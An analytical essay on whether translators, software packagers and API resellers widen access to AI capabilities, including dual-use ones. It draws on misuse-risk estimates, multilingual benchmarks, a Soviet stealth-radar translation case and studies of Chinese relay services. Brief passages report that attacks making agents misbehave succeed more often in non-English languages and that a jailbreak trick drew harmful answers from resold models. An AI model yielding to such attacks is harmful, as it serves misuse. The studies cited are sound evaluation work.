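# How translation and localization communities change who gains capability from AI tools

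## What translation and localization can add to an AI tool

Translation and localization communities are the volunteers, companies, research institutes and resellers who bring AI tools from the language and country where developers built them to users elsewhere. Some translate manuals and interfaces. Others train a model further on text in a new language, bundle it with an installer, or sell access to people the developer does not serve. Most of this work helps with ordinary tasks like schoolwork, bookkeeping and programming. Some of it may also give abilities with harmful uses to people who would otherwise lack them. It is hard to say how much, because current AI models already work in many languages and may give people the same abilities directly.

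Estimates of the danger from AI misuse depend on who gains capability from AI tools, because they begin by counting people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six factors to estimate the yearly deaths from a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. The first factor is the number of people with enough education and money to try: worldwide, about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. Good data existed only for the United States, so Righetti counted Americans and multiplied by roughly 3.5 or 4, based on measures such as the American share of the world's high earners, research spending and universities. Those measures don't show whether a graduate in Hanoi gets as much out of an AI model as a graduate in Ohio.

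Translation could change how many people gain capability from an AI tool a good deal. In one of Righetti's scenarios, a future AI system raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%. Among 20 million graduates, that is an increase from 200,000 people to 2.2 million, nearly all of whom would never want to do so. The share of biology doctorates who could do it doubles from 20% to 40%, but this adds only 30,000 people, so the increase comes overwhelmingly from people with less training. If half of the 20 million graduates could not work with the system in a language they read well, the total would fall by about a million. The scenario is hypothetical, and Righetti's 90% range for everyone capable, excluding those the authorities would stop, runs from 206,000 to 4.87 million. Better tests would narrow that range, but the Frontier Model Forum's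 *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that tests of the relevant biological and cyber abilities exist mostly in English.

### Terms

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, knowing how to pick a lock can help a locksmith let in a tenant who has lost the keys, or help a burglar get in. With AI models, the usual examples are laboratory skill and finding software flaws, which a company needs to do to repair its product and a thief needs to do to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific assessment, applies the same idea to research under the term "dual-use science".

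Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. The baseline is what the person could achieve without the model. Suppose someone mends a dripping tap in three hours with the help of web videos, and in two hours with an AI model. Three hours is the baseline and the saved hour is the uplift. For serious risks, the Frontier Model Forum wants the baseline to cover the resources, expertise, time and tools a user would have anyway. All of these vary with language. A person who searches the web in Khmer may find few videos about taps, so a model that worked as well in Khmer as in English would give them more uplift than an English speaker gets, while a model that worked badly in Khmer would give them less. Trials with English-speaking volunteers can't show which is the case.

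An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Users can keep running a copy they have downloaded, whereas they lose access to a hosted model if the provider closes their account.

Translation means putting text into another language, as when a manufacturer prints a washing machine's manual in Polish. Localization adapts a product to a language and its setting. A cookbook for Indonesian kitchens might convert cups to grams and name a flour local shops stock. Repackaging makes content easier to get or use without changing it, as when a phone shop sells a handset with the apps installed and the accounts already open.

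The difference between translating and localizing also matters when measuring risk. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may really help an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. A word-for-word translation of an English test would not reveal this risk.

An intermediary is anyone who stands between a tool's maker and its users. The intermediary's contribution is the part of a user's gain that would disappear if the intermediary were absent but the original tool remained. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the amount by which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A translated guide with 100,000 readers has contributed little if 90,000 of them could have managed with the English original or asked the model itself.

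### Four obstacles

People can fail to benefit from an AI tool for different reasons. They may not understand the language of the interface or the answers. The maker may not serve their country or accept any form of payment they have. They may lack the skill to install or operate the tool. Or the tool may work but lack the local knowledge they need, such as information about their tax office or the spare parts sold in their town.

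Research on older technology supports keeping such reasons separate. *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010) studied two slums in Bangalore, where people who could not use a device themselves still benefited when someone with digital skills used it for them. Some could not use the devices because they were illiterate, others because they did not know how to operate them, and others because they lacked money. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (GSMA, 2025), a report by the mobile operators' trade body, lists similar barriers to using mobile internet. People have not heard of it, cannot afford a phone, or lack literacy and digital skills. Some see nothing in it that is relevant to them, which is close to the fourth obstacle.

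Removing one obstacle to using an AI tool does not help if others still block the user. For example, a bookkeeper in Laos who reads only Lao might want an AI model to help with the books. A volunteer translates the manual, and the bookkeeper now understands how to open an account but has no card that the company accepts. A reseller supplies an account, but the bookkeeper does not know how to connect the tool to a spreadsheet and gives up. A friend connects it, but the books are no better than before because the tool's advice follows American tax rules.

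The same thing happens with mobile internet on a very large scale. About 3.4 billion people did not use it at the end of 2025, according to GSMA Intelligence's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity*. The great majority of non-users live within reach of a mobile broadband signal, according to GSMA's *Addressing digital inclusion and the usage gap*. Operators have given these people coverage, but other obstacles keep them offline.

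This makes it hard to assign credit. If the bookkeeper lacked only a means of payment, the reseller would provide the whole gain. If the bookkeeper lacked both payment and language, neither the reseller nor the translator would help alone, but together they would provide the whole gain. Their separate contributions therefore can't simply be added up, and whoever removes the last obstacle will look more important than the others. People can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission or a foreign bank card, but they need suitable hardware and some technical skill, so a user who gets past the payment obstacle may still be unable to run the model.

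### Three expectations

One may expect intermediaries to widen access substantially, because one competent person can write a guide or build an installer once, and thousands who could never have done so can use it. The people who gain most are those just short of managing alone, and judging by Righetti's figures, such people probably vastly outnumber the experts. Criminal markets seem to support this expectation. Underground sellers now offer ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the safety report. If the expectation is right, many users should lose the capability itself when the intermediary is removed. A busy market alone would not show that, because people also pay for convenience.

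The opposite expectation is that multilingual models make intermediaries unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes translation among the tasks that define a large language model, so the tool itself can translate. Somebody who can type a question in Vietnamese has little use for a Vietnamese manual. The same person can paste in an English error message and ask what it means, or ask for installation steps one at a time, so the model also supplies some of the technical skill they lack. Each new model also makes last year's guides and adapted versions less useful by comparison. On this view, intermediaries should add almost nothing where a model handles the language well, and should remain useful only in languages with little text to train on. This argument overlooks people who have no way of reaching a model. Models also do not work equally well, or have as many users,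 in every language.

The third expectation is that language was never the main obstacle for capable actors. A government, a large criminal group or a university laboratory can hire people who read English, and often already employs them. Such groups are held back by a lack of things that are harder to put into words or to ship. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' view that tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working at the bench, and differences between places both complicate any attempt to measure how much AI improves biological capability. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose design principles are common knowledge but which many countries have not built because manufacturing them is difficult. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier*, argues more generally that technology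 magnifies the capacities people already have. A capable group that lost its translators should therefore lose some time but little else.

All of these expectations could be true of different people, since a reseller may matter a great deal to a student and not at all to an army. The first two conflict over people with some technical training, weak English and no institution behind them. For this group, the first predicts a large contribution from intermediaries and the second predicts almost none. The third has little direct bearing on them, but it implies that the number of such people may be a poor guide to the most serious harms, if those harms need a laboratory or a factory anyway.

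### A Soviet book on radar

Translation has carried a dual-use capability across a border before. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962) showed how to calculate more accurately how metal bodies scatter radio waves, by including the extra electric currents that arise near their edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, yet the book was published openly in Russian. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated it into English in 1971 at the request of engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop, according to Hankins's *#BookReview*, a review of Westwick's history of stealth. Northrop's rivals at Lockheed used the translation too. Lockheed engineer Denys Overholser realized that an aircraft's radar reflections could be predicted before it was built, and the resulting computer program shaped the F-117 stealth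 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026).

The translation mattered, and Westwick counts Ufimtsev's theory as a major contribution to stealth, but it reached readers who were already very well prepared. Northrop had set up a radar physics group in the early 1960s. According to a project report by Northrop's Mitzner, the Air Force was paying the company from December 1970 to calculate how large objects appear on radar. Sweetman's *Stealth Before Stealth* stresses that work on hiding objects from radar began well before the 1970s. Soviet engineers had been able to read the book in their own language for nine years before the English version existed, yet the first stealth aircraft were American. Lockheed's Kelly Johnson thought the Soviets could not have copied the SR-71, an earlier Lockheed aircraft, even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and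 weld titanium. Westwick tells this story to show how much depends on manufacturing skill.

The Air Force translators removed one obstacle for Northrop and Lockheed, which already had engineers and money. That fits the third expectation fairly well, although capable readers did gain something they wanted from the translation. The case is weak evidence about anyone else. A stealth aircraft needs test ranges, factories and decades of funding, but some harmful uses of AI need little more than a laptop and an account, so the obstacles that remain after translation may be much lower for those uses.

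## How well AI works in other languages, and who uses it

AI models work less well in languages with little digital text, and people use them much less in countries where such a language dominates. But the gap in quality has shrunk quickly, and language seems to explain only a small part of the gap in use.

### Use of AI by country

The most direct evidence on use comes from *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab. It compares 147 countries and economies using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 that share was 9.9% in countries with a low-resource language and 21.3% in the rest.

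A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Misra's team sorted languages into three groups using FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They placed Spanish, Russian and Japanese in the high-resource group, Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai in the middle group, and Chichewa and Guarani in the low-resource group. The team then used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from its CIA World Factbook entry, and gave the country that language's label. They counted a country as low-resource if its language was on neither the high nor the middle list.

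Much of the raw difference must come from poverty, since many of the countries with low-resource languages also have low incomes and unreliable electricity. The researchers therefore tried to compare countries that were similar in other ways. They estimated how likely each country was to be in the low-resource group, using only its income per head, access to electricity, internet use and age structure. They then gave the other countries more weight the more they resembled the low-resource ones. In the usual form of this method, a comparison country with probability p gets the weight p/(1 − p). A poor country with a probability of 75% would get a weight of 3 and a rich one with 5% about 0.05, so the poor country would have nearly sixty times the influence. Finally, they fitted a regression to the weighted data, with the same four characteristics and a marker for low-resource status. Switching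 the marker off gives the share of AI users that the low-resource countries would be expected to have if their languages had more text.

That expected share was 12.1%, while the actual share was 10.0%. The researchers describe the gap of 2.1 percentage points as about 20%, which is its size relative to the actual share. Relative to the expected share, it is about 17%. In a country with ten million people of working age, the gap would mean about 210,000 fewer users than expected. The rest of the raw difference, more than nine points, is associated with income, electricity, internet access and age, which translators can't change.

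Misra's team concludes that language is an independent barrier to adoption. In support, the team also found a gap of between 1.7 and 2.3 points using three other statistical methods, and similar or larger effects when it classified the countries in other ways. But the estimate is imprecise. Because a few comparison countries receive most of the weight, the comparison group is statistically equivalent to only about 21 equally weighted countries. The 95% range for the gap runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and the ranges from two of the three other methods just reach zero.

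The country labels are a bigger worry. The study counts Indonesia as low-resource, although it lists Indonesian as a middle-resource language. It counts Angola, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as high-resource, presumably because of Portuguese or French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. The weighting favors poor countries like these, so the study probably relies most on the comparison countries whose labels are most doubtful. If few Congolese use AI because it works badly in Lingala, counting them as French speakers makes the language gap look smaller than it is. The labels may also reflect differences other than the amount of training text, such as whether schools teach in a European language.

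Other causes could produce the same gap. The regression leaves out education, literacy, and whether AI companies serve a country or accept its bank cards. The data also don't show which language people type in. A nurse in Malawi who uses a chatbot in English is counted the same as one who uses it in Chichewa.

If poor quality keeps people away, the gap should narrow as models improve. The study found no significant change between 2024 and 2025, but its range allows for a shift of more than a point in either direction, so the result is weak evidence either way. A better test would take a language in which a new model suddenly improved and check whether use then grew faster where that language is spoken than in neighboring countries. For now, the study shows an association consistent with a language effect, and two points is a rough guess at its size.

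### Why quality varies

Developers train language models largely on web text, and some languages have far more of it than others. English accounts for nearly half of web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while languages of poorer countries have few even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. As Misra and colleagues point out, only about 5% of people are native English speakers. French, German and Mandarin each have roughly a tenth as much web text as English, which is still plenty, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none. A model's training data may include thousands of explanations of how to bleed a radiator in English and two or three in Lao, so its answer in Lao will be less reliable. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), researchers at the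 AI company Cohere, found that models still have large gaps in ability and safety outside a handful of dominant languages.

The way models take in text adds to the problem. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from strings of characters that recur often in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, a common word like "window" is likely to get its own token, while a word with the same meaning in a script that is rare in the sample is split into several tokens.

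The AI Downside's blog post *Why AI Works Worse in Languages Other Than English* (2026) reports that an Arabic sentence takes roughly three times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, though the ratio differs between tokenizers. At three to one, a sentence that takes 20 tokens in English would take 60 in Arabic. If the price is $5 per million tokens, processing a million such sentences would cost $100 in English and $300 in Arabic. A model that can take in 120,000 tokens at once would have room for 6,000 of the English sentences but only 2,000 of the Arabic ones. People on free or flat-rate plans don't pay the extra charge, although they may reach a usage limit sooner. The charge falls mainly on those who pay by the token, including small companies that build services in languages like Arabic.

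Models can partly make up for scarce text in one language by carrying over what they learned in another. A model that learned from English manuals which oil filter fits a certain tractor may still give the wrong answer when a farmer asks in Hausa. Researchers have called this a cross-lingual knowledge barrier and found it even in large models. The barrier is probably lower between closely related languages, so models may handle a language such as Catalan, which has a modest amount of text but is closely related to Spanish, better than the amount of Catalan text would suggest.

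### Scores by language

A few years ago, AI models performed much worse in some languages than in English. On one translated test in OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic. These results are now out of date, but many general statements about AI and language are still based on models of that generation.

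Newer models have nearly closed the gap in widely written languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results for Claude models from around 2025 on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from science to law, which professionals translated into 14 languages. The strongest model's results are 96.7% for Hindi, 95.2% for Bengali, 89.5% for Swahili and 78.9% for Yoruba. The weakest model's are 80.1% for Hindi and 46.1% for Yoruba. The gap between Hindi and Yoruba is 34 points for the weakest model and 18 for the strongest, so speakers of low-resource languages gain most from a better model but are still behind.

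The differences between languages remain in 2026. Anthropic began measuring the gap between English and several low-resource languages in its system cards in February, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, it still warned that output quality varies by language in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. TrainAI's *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) announced an August test of leading models in 30 languages. In some of those languages, the models did worse on grammar than they would have by guessing. TrainAI markets the test to companies choosing a model, so it benefits from finding differences. Bad grammar also matters more to someone drafting a sales letter than to someone following repair instructions.

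Model size matters too, especially for people who run models on their own equipment. On MMMLU, a multilingual version of the same exam, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models score from 67.4% for the smallest to 88.4% for the largest. Small models also do worse in English, so language doesn't explain the whole gap. But someone who uses an open-weight model because no company will sell them an account may have to settle for a much weaker one.

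*LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tested models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya, warns that translating an English test introduces errors and bias, and leaves in questions about American law or customs that mean little elsewhere. Cohere's *Global MMLU* addresses part of this with human checks across 42 languages. OpenAI went further and worked with local experts to build a new test of Indian culture and knowledge in 12 languages, described in *Introducing IndQA* (2025).

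A translated exam probably overstates how well a model can give everyday help. A model could score well in Lao without knowing the tax rules the Laotian bookkeeper needs. Scientific knowledge depends less on place. Cell biology is the same in Hindi as in English, so these exams may measure dual-use knowledge more accurately than the ability to help with taxes, although a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

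### A reading test with native speakers

Exam scores depend on both knowing the answer and understanding the question. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested understanding alone in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*. They gave three models and 480 native speakers, 40 for each of 12 languages, short puzzles that need no outside knowledge. For example, given "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary," they had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy (she did). Native-speaking linguists adapted the 40 puzzles from English. Each person gave a one-word answer to every puzzle three times, and each model completed the whole set 40 times per language.

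| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Russian | 97% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| German | 94% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Dutch | 95% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Chinese | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
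| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

People answered between 94% and 98% of the puzzles correctly in every language. Of the three models, only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian matched them. No model did best in English, and DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company built, did worse in Chinese than either American model. In Japanese, all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

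The amount of training text alone doesn't explain these results. English has by far the most, and Misra's team puts Japanese in the high-resource group. Moskvina's team found that all three models did better in languages close to Spanish, and that having many speakers helped more in languages with non-Latin scripts. They suspect that tokenizers suit some languages better than others. GPT-4o's 92% in Catalan also seems to reflect knowledge carried over from Spanish. But with only 12 languages, several of them closely related, it's hard to separate the effects of script, language family and number of speakers.

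The models were also fairly consistent. In nine languages, Grok-3 was more likely than people to give the same verdict all three times, so asking again would seldom have corrected a wrong answer.

These scores may not apply to the models in use at the end of 2026. The three models tested are at least a generation old, and they had to answer in one word, so they couldn't work through the puzzle in writing as newer models do by default. Moskvina's team limited the answers because earlier models did better on the English version with one-word answers than with longer ones. The puzzles are also deliberately tangled, and few people phrase a request that way. The test is still good evidence that a model can write fluently in a language it understands poorly.

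### Agents in twelve languages

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. Misunderstanding a request could do more damage with an agent, which may build a whole plan on the mistake. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 tasks from four English tests into 11 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They changed only the language of the instructions, keeping each agent's model, tools and working environment the same.

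On GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, an agent running on OpenAI's o1 solved 47.4% of tasks in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages. Scores barely fell in mathematics and programming. An agent running on GPT-4 lost 0.1% on hard mathematics problems, and one running on GPT-4.1 lost 1.3% on fixing software bugs. On the fourth test, which used GPT-5-mini, attempts to make the agent misbehave succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% in other languages.

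How much performance drops outside English seems to depend on how much of the input is ordinary language. Mathematics problems are mostly symbols and programming tasks are mostly code, which looks the same whatever language the user speaks. The o1 agent lost 12% on GAIA but only 0.1% when Hofman's team gave it the mathematics problems. The pattern held when GPT-4o replaced o1 on GAIA, when Alibaba's Qwen-2 replaced GPT-5-mini on the security test, and when all four agents ran on GPT-5-mini. Faulty translations can explain some of the loss, but probably not most of it. Native speakers judged that 5.8% of the translated tasks they checked could no longer be answered with confidence. At the English success rate, those tasks would account for about three of the twelve points.

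Translating the request into English before the agent saw it raised the GAIA average from 35.8% to 42%, recovering more than half of the loss. Letting the agent decide whether to translate worked nearly as well, at 40.9%. For languages with decent machine translation, this is at least a partial workaround for missing training data, although Misra's team had written that there is "no workaround." It doesn't require a volunteer or a reseller, because a user can paste the request into ordinary translation software or the agent can translate it unprompted.

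The programming result may matter most for dual-use capabilities. Finding a flaw in software resembles repairing one, and if the same pattern holds, a programmer who writes to an agent in Korean would get nearly as much from it as one who writes in English. But the code and documentation stayed in English, and a user still has to understand what the agent has done. The 11 languages tested are also all widely written, so the test can't show how well agents work in Khmer or Amharic.

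### Translation in war zones

Unlike most users, armies have money, hardware and access to the best models, but they have too few people who speak the languages of the places where they fight. Capable groups can hire people who read English, but they may struggle to hire speakers of rarer languages. An Uzbek armed group can probably find someone who reads English more easily than the US Army can find an officer who understands Uzbek, so good AI translation might help the US Army more.

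In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, Michal Rahimi argued in June 2026 that armies should not count on AI to meet their language needs in war zones. Fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had professional proficiency in a foreign language in 2016, and only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their language target in 2023. Militaries on both sides of the Atlantic are turning to AI to fill the gap, but Rahimi gives several reasons why it will fail.

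- Models pick up biases from their training text and invent things. If a translation makes a "combatant" male by default, investigators may look for the wrong person.
- Some languages lack data. Swahili has 200 million speakers but too little text, and Uzbek lacks military vocabulary.
- Human editors can fix the errors, but with up to three corrections per sentence they are too slow for a campaign.
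- Speech is harder than writing. Recognition of Mandarin tones falls from about 95% for single tones to 80% in continuous speech.
- Grammar and context cause mistakes. Arabic has different words for the landing of a plane and the landing of a boat, and English leaves the choice open.

Rahimi also argues that machines miss gestures and etiquette, and that people resent talking to a device. An Israeli interrogator believed a suspect because of an Arabic hand gesture, which text translation would have missed.

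Some of Rahimi's account is out of date. It names no current model, and part of its evidence comes from machine translation in the Bosnian War and from the Phraselator, a handheld device that US forces used in Iraq. Claude's 89.5% in Swahili casts doubt on the idea that the language has too little text to be useful. Udinmwen (2026) also reports, in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, that a small model built for 12 African languages, including Swahili, now beats much larger ones on a language benchmark. Rahimi writes that the flexible word order of Turkic languages overwhelms AI, but DeepSeek-V3 did better in Turkish than in English on Moskvina's puzzles. Rahimi's doubt is more reasonable for Uzbek, a smaller relative of Turkish. Arabic was among the weaker languages on the same puzzles, which fits Rahimi's concern.

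Speech has also become less of an obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now include one for a live translation model, updated in August 2026. A year earlier, American soldiers tried translation apps with Angolan military medics in Luanda (Simkins, 2025, *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language gaps*). They chose at least one that allowed hands-free conversation, and also used it at a joint press conference. The account comes from an army press release, and it describes a friendly exchange in Portuguese, one of the best-served languages. Angola has more than 40 local languages, and a medic treating villagers might well need one of those instead.

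Rahimi's best evidence comes from the Israeli army, which relied on technology and then changed course. In 2025, the head of its Intelligence Corps' language school said the war in Gaza had shown how wrong it was to think machines could replace people in language work, and that the army would enlist more linguists. The head of a language school has an interest in saying this, and the remark predates the models of late 2026. But it concerns intelligence work, where a mistranslated phrase can get people killed, and Arabic, which has far more text available than Uzbek.

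## Translated guides, packaged installers and resold accounts in China

AI models handle Chinese well, and GPT-4o did better in Chinese than in English on Moskvina's puzzles. But people in mainland China have trouble using American models because the companies behind them don't serve the country. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there, and in July 2024 it began blocking software in China from accessing its models. Google doesn't offer Gemini there either. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or, since September 2025, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It gives national security as the reason in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

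Many of the people these companies turn away also read little English, so they may need more than one kind of help. Volunteers translate guides and courses. Hobbyists bundle software so that people without technical skill can install it. Sellers pass requests to American companies for customers who can't open or pay for an account themselves.

### Volunteers who translate guides

One of the most popular Chinese guides to ChatGPT is a collection of prompts, or ready-made instructions, on GitHub, a site where programmers share files. Much of this material comes from English. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-chatgpt-prompts-zb* shows a similar Chinese list. Its first prompt, which tells ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, is credited to the GitHub user who started the best-known English collection.

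The popular collection had 50,685 stars and 13,473 forks in mid-2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PlexPt / awesome-chatgpt-prompts-zh*. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy in another user's account. By mid-2026, Context Awesome's *awesome-chatgpt-prompts-zh* listed about 61,000 stars. So the collection gained roughly 50,000 stars in less than two years and only about 10,000 in the next two. GitHub projects often gain most of their stars early, whatever their subject, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that better models made ready-made prompts less useful.

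ChatGPT already understood Chinese, so the collection mostly gave readers ideas about what to ask. Software also did some of the volunteers' work. According to a file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, OpenAI and a character-conversion program helped convert the collection into the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Translating a course takes more work. Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, produced Chinese versions of courses on language models by Andrew Ng, an American computer scientist known for teaching online. The volunteers also localized the courses by adapting the code and writing Chinese prompts, so that readers could see how well a model handled Chinese, according to SourcePulse's *llm-cookbook by datawhalechina*. The project had 9,814 stars in May 2024, a year after it began, according to Ecosyste.ms. It later reached about 25,000, with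 47 contributors, but beam's *datawhalechina/llm-cookbook* labels the project "dying" and lists no changes for a year.

Datawhale's own material is now more popular than its translations. Its most popular project, with 65,500 stars, teaches readers to build AI agents from scratch. Another, with 31,200, shows Chinese beginners how to fine-tune and run Chinese and foreign open-weight models. A learner who lost access to the Ng translation could use these projects or paste the English lessons into a chatbot. The translation probably mattered most in 2023, when less material was available in Chinese and machine translation was worse.

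Translation removed only the language barrier. Many of Ng's exercises send requests to OpenAI's models, so a reader in China could understand the whole lesson and still be unable to run the code.

### Hobbyists who package image software

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was openly available once its developers released the weights in August 2022. But a beginner had to install the right versions of several programming tools, download model files of several gigabytes and understand error messages in English. Hobbyists on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, shared packages that contained everything needed, with a Chinese interface and a simple launcher, and made videos to go with them.

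Suppose a wedding photographer in Wuhan has a gaming computer but can't program. With a packaged installer, the photographer can start making backdrops the same evening. They would probably have given up without it, so nearly all of the gain comes from the hobbyist who built it. A programmer could have installed the original in an afternoon, so the package saves them only that time. Of the work described here, packaging best fits the expectation that one competent person can open a tool to thousands of others.

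The same package can also produce a fake photograph of a classmate, and the installer makes that easier by the same amount. Sellers of Chinese fraud kits similarly package tools to make crime easier.

The hobbyists' contribution has probably shrunk since 2022, because chatbots can now help with installation and Chinese companies offer image generators that need none. It is also hard to say how large it was, because people share the packages through video descriptions and file-sharing links, and no single counter records every copy. Tutorial view counts include people who never installed anything and miss people who got the file from a friend.

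### How many people use resold access

Software reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface, or API, which takes requests and returns answers. A reseller holds accounts with the American company that hosts the model and runs a relay, a server that forwards customers' requests and sends back the answers. Customers can usually pay with a local payment service. Reselling access this way breaks the American companies' terms. It also breaks Chinese regulations, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026).

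Zhang's team looked for relays in published research, because scientists often post their code. The team first checked 2,113 papers with public code from two large AI conferences in 2024. Ninety-two of the projects used a hosted language model, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial relay. The team then searched other code for the same web addresses and found 17 relays used in 187 papers. Most of the authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the study appeared.

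These figures cover only researchers who publish their code. They leave out students, small companies and everyone who buys a shared login to a chat website, so the market must be much larger. Many resellers run their relays on free software, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of one popular version. The number of relays is surely far smaller, because servers often download such software again at each update or restart, and companies also use it to manage accounts they hold legitimately.

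These counts don't measure how much capability anyone gained. Someone may star a guide intending to read it later, and a whole office may share one resold account, or one customer may use five. Prices are a little more informative, since people seldom pay for something useless. But one relay in Zhang's study charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its buyers may have had no other way to reach the model or may not have known the official price.

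To measure the capability people gain, researchers would need to watch them do a task. They could recruit people in Chengdu who read little English, give everyone the original tool and ordinary translation software, and also give half the Chinese guide or package. The difference in how many finished the task would be the intermediary's contribution. For resold access, the comparison group should have a good Chinese model, since they could use one without the reseller.

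### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Resold access adds the abilities of an American model only if the reseller actually provides that model. From September to December 2025, Zhang's team tested eight models at each of three popular relays, for 24 combinations in all. The team put a fixed set of questions to each one and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this identity check, and three more gave answers that were unusually far from the official model's. When the team tried the method on servers it had set up itself, it wrongly flagged a server running the claimed model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time, so false alarms can't explain eleven failures.

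Some buyers who paid for an American model seem to have received a Chinese one. At one relay, the model sold as GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. At two others, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, another small Chinese model. Both Chinese models are free for anyone to download.

The GPT-5 result is doubtful, though. The two supposed fakes scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a competition mathematics exam. Qwen2.5-7B, about as large as GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems when Zhang's team tested it directly. A model that small couldn't have scored so close to GPT-5. Either the check misidentified the model, or the relays sent some questions to a much better one.

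A relay can also supply the right model but make it perform worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three relays, but its score on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang's team suspects that the relays had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. A nurse who relied on such a service might do worse than with a free Chinese model or a web search.

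The relays' versions of Gemini were also less useful for harm. When the team used a known trick to get harmful answers, the official model scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale and the resold ones scored about 0.67. With other models and tricks, the resold versions sometimes scored higher.

In a newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays. For each model, they used 25 questions that the real one usually answers correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave results noticeably different from the real model's for at least one of the two models, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible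 but not established. Zhang's team found no link, but their 24 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate one.

At the worst relay, Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right, against 100% from Anthropic directly. Wu's team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six relays failed both times, but seven of the 35 relay and model pairs switched between passing and failing, so a buyer who checks a relay once can't rely on the result for long. The test also misses subtle cheating. In a simulation where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, answered a quarter of the questions in place of Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

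Customers may overpay as well. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. At $5 per million tokens, an extra 60,000 would add 30 cents to each request. Wu's team could compare the reported tokens with the account balance at six relays, and confirmed at one that customers paid for the extra tokens.

The relays Wu tested had English websites and took cards or PayPal, and the test requests all came from the United States, so these relays may differ from those that serve China. If anything, I expect the Chinese market to be worse, because customers who can't reach the official model can't compare the resold one with it.

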